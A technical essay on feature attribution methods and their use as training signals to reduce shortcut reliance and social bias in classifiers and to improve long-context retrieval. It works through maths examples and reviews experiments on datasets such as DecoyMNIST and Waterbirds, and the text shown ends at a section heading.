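# Feature attributions as training signals for reducing bias and improving long-context retrieval

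## What feature attributions are and how training can use them

A feature attribution is a set of scores that measure how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. The parts are pixels in an image, columns in a table or word pieces (tokens) in a text. Engineers mostly compute attributions to inspect a trained model. A smaller line of research uses the scores in training, either to stop a model from relying on features it should ignore or to make it use features it underuses.

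A classifier that flags toxic comments might give the sentence "My neighbour is Muslim and teaches chemistry" a 0.80 probability of being toxic. Nothing in the sentence is hostile, so a developer would want to know what produced that score. An attribution might assign 0.50 to "Muslim" and very little to the other words, which would suggest that the model treats the mention of a religion as evidence of abuse. The developer could then train the model further with a penalty for high attribution to that word. Whether this works depends on what the attribution measures, which varies between the common methods.

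### Six ways to compute the score

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a general definition of attribution. For a network $F$ with $n$ inputs, an attribution at input $x$ relative to a baseline $x'$ is a vector $(a_1,\ldots,a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$. The baseline represents the absence of information, such as a black image or a text whose embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the network) are all zero. Some methods don't use a baseline. Below, $f(x)$ is the model's output for the class of interest and $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$.

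The simplest score is the size of the gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to draw saliency maps for image classifiers, at the cost of a single backward pass through the network:

$$\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert_2$$

It measures how fast the output would change if the embedding of token $i$ moved slightly. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, call this sensitivity and distinguish it from saliency, the effect of the word that is actually there. Gradient times input measures saliency:

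$$\nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

This is a straight-line estimate of how much the output would drop if the embedding shrank to zero.

Both scores depend on the slope at one point, and they fail where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. This function climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the input has plainly raised the output from its baseline value of 0, yet the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from baseline to input:

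$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which is the whole change in $F$. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, programs approximate the integral by averaging roughly 20 to 300 gradients.

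Occlusion drops calculus and erases the token:

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i = 0)$$

Leave-one-out attribution measures how much a model's output falls when one token is removed. A text of $n$ tokens needs $n+1$ runs of the model. Bastings and Filippova point out that a sentence with a missing token may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output can fall because the input is odd rather than because the token mattered.

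Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on them:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ is the expected output given only the features in $S$. The score is the average change in expected output from adding feature $i$, taken over every order in which the features could be added. A sentence of 30 tokens has about a billion subsets, so practical versions sample subsets or fit a weighted regression.

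Attention weights are the cheapest candidate, because a transformer computes them anyway:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}$$

One attention layer computes a match score $e_i$ for position $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight the layer gives that position when it mixes information. Bastings and Filippova see no good reason to interpret this weight as a token's importance to the prediction. The weight describes one stage of the computation, and by that stage the vector at position $i$ may already contain information from other words. Many studies use it anyway. *Going Beyond XAI* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024), the main survey of the field, treats "rationale", "attention" and "saliency map" as interchangeable terms, so the results it groups together are based on rather different quantities.

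The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ shows how far the methods can disagree. Take the point $(1, 3)$, where the output is 1, and a baseline of $(0, 0)$. Sundararajan and colleagues calculate the scores for integrated gradients and Shapley values, and the other rows follow from the formulas above.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 1 |
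| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

All of these rows are correct. The occlusion scores reflect that removing either input makes the output collapse, while the integrated gradients scores reflect that only $x_1$ limited the output along the path. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves a more general result about the condition that the scores in a group of features add up to the change in output when the whole group is removed. The methods it compares all satisfy this condition for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly. Axioms also leave a choice between methods. The original paper on integrated gradients argued that its method was the only one with certain desirable properties, but later work found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations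 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then restored uniqueness with four different sets of axioms, each within a restricted class of methods.

With a model that writes text, the developer also has to choose which output to explain. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) offers scores that explain the next word, the whole distribution over possible next words, or the model's confidence. In one demonstration with the small language model LLaMA-3.2 1B, the scores traced the prediction that a person is "liberal" to the word "Columbia", and the prediction "conservative" to "the South".

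### Faithful scores and convincing ones

An attribution can look right but misrepresent how the model works. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithful explanations, which reflect how the model arrived at its output, from plausible ones, which convince a human reader. The score of 0.50 on "Muslim" is plausible to anyone who has heard of biased classifiers, but it is faithful only if the output depends on that word. Comparing attributions with words that human annotators highlighted cannot show whether the scores are faithful, because annotators mark what a model ought to use.

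An attribution can help people make better decisions even if it carries no information about which words the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with its help because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers.

Tests of faithfulness therefore intervene on the input. Gao and colleagues describe two common measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted probability after deleting the highlighted words, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the fall after deleting everything else, and it should be near zero. Both measures have the problem with erased sentences. They also favour occlusion by construction, since the comprehensiveness of a single word is its occlusion score. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail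 somewhere and recommend asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task and region of inputs.

Faithfulness is easily confused with agreement with human annotation. Gao and colleagues separate the two in their survey, but then illustrate faithfulness with a medical model whose explanation matches the knowledge of human experts, which is agreement again. This confusion is harmful in training. If a developer penalises attribution scores on religious words, those scores will be low afterwards because the training objective directly reduced them. Evidence that the model has changed must come from a separate test, such as replacing the word and observing the output.

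### The faults that training is meant to repair

The fault in the toxicity example is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to carry over to harder conditions, such as real use. The word can also refer to the feature behind the rule, which predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. If most training comments that mention Muslims are abusive, "Muslim" predicts the label in that data, but a model that relies on it will wrongly flag the comment about the chemistry teacher. Test data from the same source will share the pattern, so testing on it won't reveal the problem.

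Social bias in a classifier concerns how its outputs and errors vary with the social group in the text. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, measure it in two ways. Group disparity compares accuracy, false positive rates or false negative rates between groups: does the classifier wrongly flag harmless comments about Muslims more often than harmless comments about Christians? Individual unfairness takes one text, swaps the group and records the change:

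$$IU(x) = \Bigl|\, f_{\hat y}(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1} \sum_{g' \neq g} f_{\hat y}\bigl(x^{(g')}\bigr) \Bigr|$$

Here $\hat y$ is the label the model predicted for the original text, $g$ is the group named in that text, $G$ is the set of groups, and $x^{(g')}$ is the text with $g'$ substituted for $g$. If the neighbour sentence scores 0.80 with "Muslim", 0.35 with "Christian" and 0.55 with "Jewish", its individual unfairness is $0.80 - 0.45 = 0.35$. A repair can improve one measure and worsen another, and Wang and colleagues found no conventional debiasing method that consistently improved all of them. Bias and shortcuts overlap but are not the same. If a group name still predicted the label after deployment, it would not be a shortcut, but many people would still object to its use.

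Long prompts can cause the opposite fault, in which the model neglects a feature that matters. Long-context retrieval means finding and using the relevant passage inside a long prompt, such as one clause in a stack of contracts. The standard check is the needle-in-a-haystack test. The tester hides a single fact ("the spare key is in locker 214") in a long stretch of unrelated text, asks the model where the spare key is, and repeats this with longer texts and with the fact at different depths. The score is the share of correct answers. Because the tester knows where the answer is, no annotator is needed to identify which tokens deserve a high attribution. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses the test to locate retrieval heads, which are attention heads that tend to copy tokens from the relevant passage into the output. The test is a narrow measure of skill because the fact stands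 out from the surrounding text and one lookup answers the question.

Prompt length also limits the choice of method. Occluding the tokens of a 100,000-token prompt one at a time takes 100,001 runs of the model, whereas a gradient score still takes one forward and one backward pass.

### Three routes into training

Gao and colleagues call the field explanation-guided learning and write its general objective as a sum of three terms:

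$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{pred}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{exp}}\bigl(g(f), \hat M\bigr) + \beta\, \Omega\bigl(g(f)\bigr)$$

$L_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss. $L_{\text{exp}}$ compares the model's explanation $g(f)$ with a "right" explanation $\hat M$, usually a human annotation, and $\Omega$ favours explanations with generally desirable properties, such as sparsity or smoothness. Among the approaches in the survey, Zaidan and colleagues made extra training examples by masking the words that justified a label, to teach the classifier to be less certain without them. Ross and colleagues introduced the "right for the right reasons" loss, which penalises gradients on features that an annotator has ruled out. Later work applied the penalty to inner layers of image networks instead of pixels, and used integrated gradients to apply it to a detector of toxic conversations. The survey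 found mostly encouraging results but two persistent obstacles: annotations are expensive, and annotators miss relevant features or include irrelevant ones.

The survey sorts methods by whether they guide explanations of single examples or of the whole model. A more useful distinction for judging whether an attribution remains trustworthy is whether the optimiser can change it directly.

With an attribution penalty it can. The developer supplies a mask $m$, with $m_i = 1$ for features the model should not rely on, and adds a term to the loss:

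$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i m_i\, a_i(x; \theta)^2$$

The attribution $a_i$ depends on the model's weights $\theta$, and training differentiates through it, which restricts the choice of method. Wang and colleagues left out KernelSHAP and two other methods because they are hard to differentiate, and tried integrated gradients in only one setting because it takes a lot of time and memory. Differentiating through the attribution also creates the main risk to faithfulness. The optimiser can lower the penalty by making the output independent of the word "Muslim", or by reshaping the function so that the score is small while the output still depends on the word. The flat function above shows that the second outcome is possible, since a penalty on the gradient is already zero at $x = 2$, though moving $x$ back to 0 would change the output completely.

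Alternatively, a developer can use the scores to select, alter or reweight training examples, then train with an ordinary loss. Wang and colleagues cite two projects that used LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one prediction) or SHAP to find influential sensitive features and removed them before training. Other methods in Gao and colleagues' survey multiply each feature by its importance, to amplify the relevant parts of an example, or blank those parts out. No gradient flows through the attribution as long as the program treats it as a fixed number. If the program recomputes a mask at every step and leaves it inside the differentiated calculation, the method has the same weakness as a penalty. Unfaithful attributions cause a different kind of harm here, because they lead the developer to remove or amplify the wrong features, and the model then learns from poor data.

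The third possibility is to turn the attribution into a reward, or into a pair of answers of which training should favour one. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, let a frozen copy of the starting model judge whether an answer meets a written criterion. They compute gradient times input for the judge's verdict, giving each token $t$ of the answer a score $b_t$, and divide the reward $r$ accordingly:

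$$r_t = \frac{\exp(b_t/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(b_k/\tau)}\; r$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how unevenly the formula divides the reward among tokens. A backward pass runs through the judge, but the model being trained receives only the rewards $r_t$, so no gradient flows through the attribution to its weights. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method beat the stronger of two baselines by 3.8 points on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, and by 1.1 points on ResearchQA. Both baselines gave each answer a single reward, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from attribution and how much from using token-level rewards at all. Oddly, the formula still gives a small positive share of the reward to tokens that counted against a favourable verdict.

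*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) divides the output of a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of a solution, among tokens, using the padding token as its baseline. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) distinguishes a token's importance to the reward from the effect of making that token more likely, which is what the training step does. It therefore estimates the change in reward along the direction of the update. *From Interpretability to Performance* builds preference pairs by sampling one answer from the intact model and one from a copy with its retrieval heads switched off. It then trains the model to prefer the intact model's answer through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. This is component attribution rather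 than feature attribution, because the scores belong to attention heads.

A frozen judge limits the damage to explanations because training cannot change the judge's gradients. But the model can still learn to write text that the judge scores too highly.

Some direct evidence that gradient flow matters comes from a related technique. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained probes, simple classifiers that detect toxicity from a model's internal activations, and used them to train the language model Gemma-3-1B. One method used a penalty that sent gradients through the frozen probe into the model. The other used the probe only to pick the preferred and rejected answers for DPO. They then measured how well the probes still detected toxicity, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The probes used in training scored 0.942 to 0.958 after training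 with the penalty and 0.977 to 0.987 after DPO, compared with 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning. The lower scores with the penalty fit the worry about penalties, but the gap is small and comes from a single noisy run per condition. The training data also differed, since the penalty runs fine-tuned the model on toxic comments, while the DPO runs trained it on its own less toxic replies.

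## What an attribution penalty guarantees in theory

A low attribution penalty does not guarantee that the output no longer depends on the masked features. The penalty measures the model only at particular points, so the output can still change between them. The information in a masked feature can also reach the model through unmasked features.

### The right-for-the-right-reasons loss

Most later work starts from the loss that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed for classifiers. For training examples $n$, features $d$ and classes $k$, it is

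$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Bigl(m_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is the task loss, which is small when the model gives a high probability $\hat y_{nk}$ to the correct label. The second is the penalty, which grows with the squared gradient wherever the mask $m_{nd}$ is 1. The third is weight decay, a standard term that pulls all the weights $\theta_i$ towards zero.

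Ross and colleagues considered the opposite approach, increasing gradients on relevant features. They rejected it because nobody knows in advance how large to make them, and those gradients should be small far from the decision boundary. Examples without a mask add nothing to the penalty, so a developer can annotate only part of the data.

The penalty acts on the gradient of the summed log-probabilities because that worked best in practice, and the two-class case suggests a reason. Let $p$ be the probability of one class and $z$ its logit, the score that the network converts into a probability. The penalised gradient is then $(1-2p)\,\partial z/\partial x$. The gradient of the probability itself is $p(1-p)\,\partial z/\partial x$, which shrinks as the model becomes confident, so a penalty on it would weaken on the examples the model had learned. The log version stays strong on those examples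 but vanishes at $p = 0.5$, however steep the logit is.

Choosing $\lambda_1$ is difficult because tuning it on held-out data that contains the same shortcut favors models that use the shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the task loss and the penalty are roughly equal in magnitude, and report that being off by a factor of ten does little harm.

### What a gradient of a gradient costs

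The penalty contains a derivative with respect to the input, and training requires differentiating it with respect to the weights. A program runs the model forward, backpropagates to the input to get the gradient, computes the penalty, and then backpropagates through both earlier passes to get the penalty's gradient with respect to the weights. Drucker and Le Cun used this procedure, called double backpropagation, in 1992 to shrink all input gradients at once.

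A network with one hidden unit, $f(x) = v\,\sigma(wx+b)$, shows what the extra pass computes. Its input gradient is $vw\,\sigma'(wx+b)$. Differentiating that with respect to $w$ gives

$$v\,\sigma'(wx+b) + vwx\,\sigma''(wx+b)$$

so the second derivative of the activation function enters. For ReLU the second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. A penalty on the slope of $f$ can therefore flatten the piece of the function on which a training point sits, but it gives the optimiser no signal about where the next piece begins.

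An attribution penalty moderately increases training time. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, found that training with the gradient penalty took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training on a set of skin-lesion images. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, found that the weight gradients of such a penalty took 2.5 times as long to compute as those of the task loss. To reduce the number of these slow steps, they train one model to satisfy the constraint and a second on the labels and the first model's predictions.

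Other attributions are less suited to a training penalty than input gradients are. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input for every explanation. In timings by Ross and colleagues on a laptop, one LIME explanation of a newsgroup post took 2.59 seconds and one gradient took 0.00052 seconds. At that rate, LIME explanations for 10,000 posts would add about seven hours to each of the many training passes. LIME also selects a limited number of features, and a yes-or-no selection has no useful derivative. Integrated gradients are differentiable, but a 50-step approximation needs 50 gradients per example, and the second backward pass must go through all of them. If the developer only wants the joint effect of the masked features, occlusion needs one extra run with all of them erased and no second derivative.

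### A zero penalty on a model that uses the shortcut

Suppose a shortcut $s$ lies between 0 and 1, and the output depends on it as

$$f(s) = 3s^2 - 2s^3, \qquad f'(s) = 6s(1-s)$$

All the training data lie at $s=0$ or $s=1$, as they would if $s$ recorded the absence or presence of a word.

| $s$ | Output | Slope | Second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.54 | 4.8 |
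| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.54 | −4.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −6 |

The slope is zero at every training point, so a penalty on the slope is also zero. Yet changing $s$ from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1. If the label equals $s$ throughout the training data, this model also predicts every label perfectly, and neither the task loss nor the penalty pushes the optimiser away from it.

Other attributions notice the dependence. Occlusion at $s=1$ gives $f(1)-f(0)=1$. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 give

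$$(1-0)\int_0^1 6\alpha(1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = 3-2 = 1$$

Only weight decay still discourages this model, because it favours functions that bend gently. If the second derivative never exceeds $M$ in size and the slope is zero at both ends, the slope can rise to at most $M/2$ at the midpoint. The output can then change by at most $M/4$, the area of the triangle under the graph of the slope. With $M = 0.4$, the output could change by no more than 0.1, whereas the cubic has $M = 6$.

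Heo and colleagues reach the same conclusion by analysing a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. They require the gradient with respect to the irrelevant feature to be zero at every training point. Under their first theorem, changing that feature still changes the output, by at least an amount that scales with how sharply the functions tend to bend. The proof assumes that the change in the feature is much smaller than the distance to any training point, so I would not use it to estimate precisely how much the feature still affects the output.

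For a two-layer ReLU network, the change has an upper bound that grows with the squared size of the weights, which weight decay reduces. But weight decay does not distinguish between masked and relevant features, so a setting strong enough to remove the model's dependence on masked features also weakens its response to the features it should use.

### Penalising the steepest slope nearby

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, attack the problem at its source by looking beyond the training points. Their objective, R4 (for "robustly right for the right reasons"), penalises the largest masked gradient within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each example:

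$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \max_{\lVert \xi\rVert \le \varepsilon} \bigl\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m\odot \xi)\bigr\rVert_2$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so the perturbation $\xi$ moves only masked features. In the example, the slope reaches 0.54 within a radius of 0.1 around $s=0$ and its maximum of 1.5 within a radius of 0.5, so the penalty is no longer zero.

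A short argument turns this into a guarantee. Suppose the masked gradient stays below $\delta$ throughout the neighbourhood. Pick any allowed perturbation $\xi$ and follow the output along the straight line towards it, $h(t) = f(x + t\,m\odot\xi)$ for $t$ from 0 to 1. By the mean value theorem, some point $c$ on the way satisfies

$$h(1)-h(0) = h'(c) = \bigl(m\odot\nabla_x f(x + c\,m\odot\xi)\bigr)\cdot \xi$$

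The first factor has length at most $\delta$ and the second at most $\varepsilon$, so the output changes by at most $\delta\varepsilon$. For the cubic with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the bound is $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, and the actual change from $s=0$ to $s=0.5$ is 0.5.

The guarantee depends on the radius as well as the slope. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the neighbourhoods of $s=0$ and $s=1$ meet, so a slope below 0.1 in both would limit the function's total change between $s=0$ and $s=1$ to 0.1. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the slope is unconstrained between 0.1 and 0.9, so a function can be flat near the ends and steep in between without being penalised.

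Ghitu and colleagues derive a slightly weaker bound, $\delta\varepsilon(1+\varepsilon/2)$, from a Taylor expansion. The extra term comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose size they claim is "trivially" below $\delta$ because the gradient is. This is wrong, because the cubic's slope never exceeds 1.5 between 0 and 1 but its second derivative reaches 6. The stated bound still holds, since the mean value theorem proves a tighter one without the Hessian. They also criticise a rival method, by Heo and colleagues, for neglecting the second-order part of the change. That criticism is mistaken, because any method that limits the output over the whole neighbourhood limits changes of every order.

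Finding the true maximum is intractable for a neural network, so Ghitu and colleagues offer three approximations:

- Rand-R4 samples random perturbations of the masked features and keeps the worst.
- Adv-R4 searches for a bad perturbation by repeated gradient steps, as an adversarial attack does.
- Cert-R4 uses interval bound propagation. It replaces each masked feature with a range of values and carries the ranges through the forward and backward passes, which yields a range that must contain every possible gradient. Each interval calculation costs at most four times an ordinary forward and backward pass.

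Random sampling and gradient search can miss the maximum, so a low value from either does not rule out higher values elsewhere in the neighbourhood. Only Cert-R4 gives an upper limit, but its ranges become too wide to be useful in large networks. Ghitu and colleagues report no Cert-R4 results for their text dataset or for the larger image model ResNet-18.

The formulas printed for the approximations also differ from the objective, because they measure how far the gradient moves from its value at $x$ rather than the gradient's size. For the simplest shortcut model, $f(s)=s$, the slope is 1 everywhere, so the objective gives 1 but the printed approximations give 0. Adding the ordinary gradient penalty would fix this, since the gradient's size at a nearby point is at most its size at $x$ plus the size of the change.

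Text raises a further difficulty because the mean value argument requires gradients at points between real words. Ghitu and colleagues swap marked words for others from a list of spurious words and compute gradients only at the resulting sentences. In the example, those sentences are at $s=0$ and $s=1$, the two points where the slope is zero. They also use the gradient of the training loss, which shrinks as the model fits an example, even if the model needed the masked word to fit it.

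### Bounding the output directly

Heo and colleagues leave attributions out of the objective. They alter the masked features and demand that the model still predict the right label:

$$L = \ell\bigl(f(x), y\bigr) + \alpha \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\bigl(f(x + \epsilon\odot m), y\bigr)$$

Here $\ell$ is the task loss, and no masked feature may move by more than $\kappa$. For an example with $s=0$ and label 0, setting $\kappa=1$ allows the maximization to move $s$ to 1, where the cubic outputs 1 and the loss is large. With $\kappa=0.1$ the output reaches only 0.028, so this method depends on its radius just as R4 does.

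The second theorem, also for a Gaussian process, gives an upper bound on the change in output that is proportional to the "coverage" of training. Coverage is the largest distance, along the irrelevant feature, from any input to the nearest input on which the model has a low loss. Good training shrinks this distance, which lowers the bound without making the whole model smoother.

In practice, the inner maximum is again the hard part. Gradient search for the worst perturbation took 4.9 times as long as ordinary training, and interval bounds took 2.2 times as long. The paper calls this a ten-fold saving, which its timings do not support. Heo and colleagues advise using interval bounds only for networks with fewer than four layers.

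A version that adds random noise instead of searching for the worst case takes less compute, but it can fail when there are many irrelevant features. Heo and colleagues prove this for a linear model with $D$ irrelevant features that all equal the label, plus one relevant feature that equals the label with noise of variance $1/K$. Training with random noise gives the irrelevant features a combined weight of $D/(D+K)$. With $K=10$, that is 9% for one irrelevant feature and 99% for a thousand. Independent noise in a thousand features mostly cancels out, so the model can rely on their average. A worst-case search would move them all in the same direction, so the proof does not apply to it, although the search itself gets harder in high dimensions.

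Ghitu and colleagues argue that R4 works better when there are many features. For a linear model with $k$ irrelevant features, they limit the size of the irrelevant weights to $\sqrt{k}\,\tau/\varepsilon$ under the method of Heo and colleagues and to $\tau$ under R4. But $\tau$ is a change in output in the first limit and a gradient in the second, which weakens the comparison. The factor $\sqrt{k}$ comes from treating the features one at a time. If no perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can move a linear output by more than $\tau$, the irrelevant weights have a total length of at most $\tau/\varepsilon$, whatever $k$ is. The two methods therefore constrain the same thing in linear models. In nonlinear models, R4 also penalizes small, steep fluctuations that barely affect the output, while the method of Heo and colleagues allows any change that leaves the label easy to predict.

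### Why a better attribution does not settle the matter

Integrated gradients caught the cubic, so a developer might simply penalise those instead. But they miss other models. Let a relevant feature $x$ and a shortcut $s$ combine as $f(s,x) = s(1-2x)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,1)$. The score of $s$ is

$$\int_0^1 (1-2\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0$$

Along the path, $s$ first raises the output and then lowers it, and the two effects cancel. But removing $s$ from the input changes the output from −1 to 0. The plain gradient at that input is −1, so the simple penalty would have worked here.

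Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such failures are general. Their theorems cover methods that satisfy completeness and are also linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear here if, for a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Suppose a user sees only the scores at one input and must decide, say, whether the output is sensitive to small changes in a feature. If the possible models include enough piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of reasonable size do, no decision rule is guaranteed to beat random guessing, because infinitely many pairs of models share the same scores but behave in opposite ways near the input.

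This worst-case result shows that a low score does not guarantee that the penalty worked. It does not prove that a penalty on integrated gradients will fail, because it assumes nothing about how the model was trained, and training might favour models whose scores are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. A counterfactual swap does this after training, and Heo and colleagues' objective does it during training.

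### From annotated examples to new ones

A developer also needs the penalty's effect to carry over to examples outside the training set. Pukdee and colleagues give conditions under which it does. They treat an explanation as a constraint, such as "the gradient on this feature must be near zero", and define a score $\phi$ for how badly a model violates it. If a model satisfies the constraint on $k$ randomly drawn examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its expected violation on new examples is at most

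$$2R_k(\mathcal G) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2k}}$$

In this formula, $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The Rademacher complexity $R_k(\mathcal G)$ measures how easily the violation scores of the available models could fit random noise. With 1,000 annotated examples and 95% confidence, the second term is about 0.05, but the first can be very large for flexible models.

The main theorem of Pukdee and colleagues shows how constraints can reduce the number of labels needed. A constraint rules out some models, and choosing among fewer models takes less data, but a constraint that is too strict also rules out the accurate ones. For linear models with inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, knowing the direction of the correct gradient to within a small angle $\tau$ multiplies the complexity of the model class by roughly $\tau$. For two-layer networks, they prove a gain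 when the gradient stays close enough to that of a reference model almost everywhere. Both results assume much more knowledge than a mask provides, since a mask only marks which gradients should be small.

These theorems assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, but shortcuts are a problem because that assumption fails. In the cubic example, suppose $s$ stops predicting the label after deployment but still takes only the values 0 and 1. The slope remains zero on every new example, so the constraint still holds, but the model is wrong whenever $s$ disagrees with the label.

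### When the model finds a proxy

A model can ignore a masked feature and still preserve most of that feature's effect. Suppose $g$ is 0 or 1 for two social groups of equal size, and the original model outputs $g$ itself. The groups' mean outputs are 1 and 0, a gap of 1.0. A penalty on $g$ then makes the model output a proxy $q$ instead, perhaps a dialect word or a postcode, which matches $g$ for 90% of the people in each group. The mean outputs are now 0.9 and 0.1, so the gap is still 0.8.

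The gradient, occlusion and integrated gradients all correctly assign $g$ a score of zero, because the model no longer uses it. R4 would detect no slope anywhere. Swapping $g$ while holding $q$ fixed does not change the output, so individual unfairness falls from 1 to 0. But if the outputs are decisions to flag comments and all the comments are harmless, the two groups' false positive rates are 90% and 10%, a disparity of 80 percentage points. More proxies increase the disparity. With three that each match $g$ 90% of the time and err independently, a majority vote matches $g$ 97.2% of the time, and the disparity rises to 94.4 percentage points.

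Shapley values behave differently if they use the true expected output given the known features. For a person with $g=q=1$, the score of $g$ falls only from 0.3 to 0.2 when the model switches to the proxy, because knowing $g$ still helps to predict the output. A penalty on this score would therefore also penalize use of the proxy to some extent. However, common approximations of SHAP treat features as independent, which makes the score of $g$ drop to zero like the other scores.

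Correlated features are a problem for attribution in general. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear. The proof requires only that equally good models exist that rely on different features. If one model uses $g$ and another uses an interchangeable proxy, a ranking that stays the same for both must misdescribe one of them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for whole groups can avoid the problem.

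In training, the equivalent of a group score is a mask that covers $g$ and its proxies together. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can shift to other shortcuts when the mask covers only some of them, and they regard this as a failure to identify the shortcuts. The annotator must therefore know every proxy in advance. Some proxies also carry legitimate information. A dialect word may reveal the speaker's group and also change what the sentence means, and masking it removes both kinds of information.

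## Experiments with a known shortcut

When the shortcut is known, experimenters can check whether attribution guidance worked without looking at attributions. They plant a feature that gives away the label in the training data, or find a dataset that already contains one. They train one model with guidance and one without, then test both on data where the feature no longer predicts the label. A model that depends on the feature will make mistakes on this data, even if its attribution scores for the feature are low.

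Average accuracy can hide those mistakes if few test examples contradict the shortcut, so most studies also report worst-group accuracy. They sort the test examples into groups, such as waterbirds on land, and give the accuracy for the group where the model does worst.

### Digits, skin lesions and birds

Ross and colleagues built DecoyMNIST from MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They added a 4 by 4 pixel grey square to a random corner of each image. In the training images, the shade of the square is $255 - 25y$, where $y$ is the digit, so every 3 has a square of shade 180. In the test images, the shade is random. The mask covers the square.

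A small network that got 96% of ordinary MNIST test digits right scored 99.6% on DecoyMNIST's training images and 55% on its test images. In one example, it classified a 7 as a 3 because of the shade in the corner.

The skin-lesion images come from ISIC, a public collection of benign and malignant lesions. The shortcut in this dataset arose naturally. About half of the benign images show a coloured bandage, so a network can learn that a bandage means no cancer. Researchers divide the images into benign lesions with a bandage, benign lesions without one, and cancers, and only the first group has masks. The evidence is indirect because there is no group of cancers with a bandage, where the shortcut would do the most harm. Researchers instead rely on the expectation that a model that uses bandages should do worse on lesions without them.

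Waterbirds is a dataset of images made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto land or water backgrounds. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images in Waterbirds-95 and in all of them in Waterbirds-100. In the test images, each type appears equally often on land and on water. Waterbirds on land are usually the hardest group to classify.

### From input gradients to bounding boxes

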